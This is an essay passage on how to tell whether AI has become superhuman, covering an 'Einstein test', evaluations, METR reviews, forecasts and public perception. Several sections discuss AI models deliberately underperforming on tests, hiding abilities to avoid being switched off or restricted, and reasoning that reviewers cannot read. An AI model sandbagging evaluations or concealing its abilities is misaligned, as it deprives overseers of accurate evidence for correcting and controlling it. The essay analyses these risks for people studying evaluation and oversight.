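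Benrimoh and colleagues accept that failing the test would prove little, because an AI that could not rediscover relativity from the texts of 1905 might still make new discoveries from the far larger collection available now. They argue, though, that human brains become intelligent with far less text, so a well-designed AI should too. But this assumes that machines will become superhuman in the way people become intelligent. If they do it by learning from enormous amounts of data, the test will not detect them.

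Ranke-4B, a family of small language models that researchers in Zurich and Cologne trained only on historical texts, illustrates the shortage. The training text for its earliest version ends in 1913, two years before Einstein completed general relativity, so in principle the model could attempt to derive that theory. However, the researchers built it to study the past, and a project of this kind meets only the first requirement of the test. They trained it on about 80 billion tokens (pieces of words), while Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion, or 450 times as many.

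In 2026, models trained on current knowledge solved famous open problems in mathematics, as the proposal's second phase requires, without going through the first phase. But somebody had already stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely, whereas Einstein had to find a new way of describing space and time. Xie found no great new theory in the machine proofs, so the Einstein test could still provide evidence about that kind of creativity.

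### When a machine shows less than it can do

In 1950, Alan Turing considered a machine that deliberately performs below its ability. One objection to his test was that a judge could identify the machine by giving it arithmetic problems, because it would be too accurate. Turing replied that it would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator" (quoted in Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*). Its programmers would make it hide its skill so that it could pass for human.

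Designers already make machines perform below their ability for ordinary reasons. Trazzi and Yampolskiy give the example of video games in which enemies miss their first shot so that the player notices the attack. They propose limiting the memory and speed of a general AI to keep it safe. Such limits can mislead people about what the underlying system can do. Claude Fable 5's safeguards leave some replies to a weaker model, and someone who judges Fable 5 by those replies will underrate it.

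A superintelligent machine might also have its own reasons to hide, as Dyson suspected. If it wanted to survive, it would be careful about when and to whom it revealed itself, and might wait until its energy supply was secure. Philosophers have compared this to the God of the Bible, who reveals himself to particular people at moments he chooses. But the wish to survive is a feature of living things and doesn't follow from intelligence, so a machine could know how to protect itself without wanting to.

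The argument doesn't have to assume that the machine has a survival instinct. A machine with a long-term goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't pursue the goal once it was off. But this gives it a reason to hide its ability on a test only if it also expects a high score to get it switched off or restricted.

Researchers have found that some recent models can recognise tests and sometimes underperform in them on purpose. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, because a machine that fails may not have tried, while solving a problem without cheating proves that it can. This makes it easier to show by testing that a machine is superhuman at a task than to show that it isn't. This is a practical difficulty, unlike the impossibility argued from Rice's theorem.

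Testers can look for concealment in a model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. This works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of Astra's time horizon without written reasoning, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. A model with that ability can do a fair amount of thinking that reviewers cannot read.

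Gradual progress offers some protection, because a machine's weaker predecessors would probably be worse at hiding their abilities. If testers had an independent 30% chance of catching each of five successive versions, they would catch at least one 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). A sudden jump in ability would remove most of that protection.

### How well warnings have worked so far

In August 2026 OpenAI stated that it could no longer rule out "critical" ability in cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. This is different from finding that a model has reached that level. Once models score near the maximum on a test, a company may be unable to show that they are below a threshold. It can wait for proof that they have crossed it, or take precautions because it can't show that they haven't. Taking precautions gives people more time but leads to some false alarms.

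METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report assessed the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. An argument that a machine is too weak to do much harm becomes less convincing as the machine improves, and fails if it becomes generally superhuman.

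The next month METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI itself was probably responsible for most of the increase, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's "intelligence explosion".) METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers. That may be a good reason, but the redactions prevent officials from checking the warning themselves.

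Forecasters reacted quickly. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The *Update* reported that all of its forecasters now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW. A government that had planned around Sentinel's previous date would have lost about three of its five years of preparation.

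Forecasts based on tests have also underestimated the pace of progress. The researchers who estimated Astra's horizon without written reasoning had used data up to April 2026 to predict that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra had probably reached about 30 minutes by the autumn. For real work, Naam's figures suggest that the original "AI 2027" scenario predicted too much progress, since it implied task lengths more than 100 times those inside OpenAI and Google. Officials therefore have to ask what kind of work a forecast covers before deciding whether it leaves them enough time.

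### Who believes the warnings

The public has tended to expect slower progress than experts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking AI experts and members of the public the same questions. The median expert predicted that self-driving cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the public's median was 12%. This is indirect evidence about ability, because adoption also depends on prices and regulation. People also answered before the mathematical results of 2026.

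Surveys about AI's effects are even less informative on this point. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. People who expect harm may think AI is overrated, or may fear it because they think it will be very capable.

Some experts have judged the models without waiting for a test. Huxiu's *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen as saying that the top models are better economists than he is, by which he meant better at answering economic questions. He said that he could not stump them and was relieved that he no longer had to consult his colleagues so often. Cowen recognised the models' ability at about the time he began to rely on them, and he could still go back to his colleagues. A finance ministry planning its staffing would need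 more than one economist's impression. It would have to compare the models with its own best people, and decide before seeing the results which score would change its plans.
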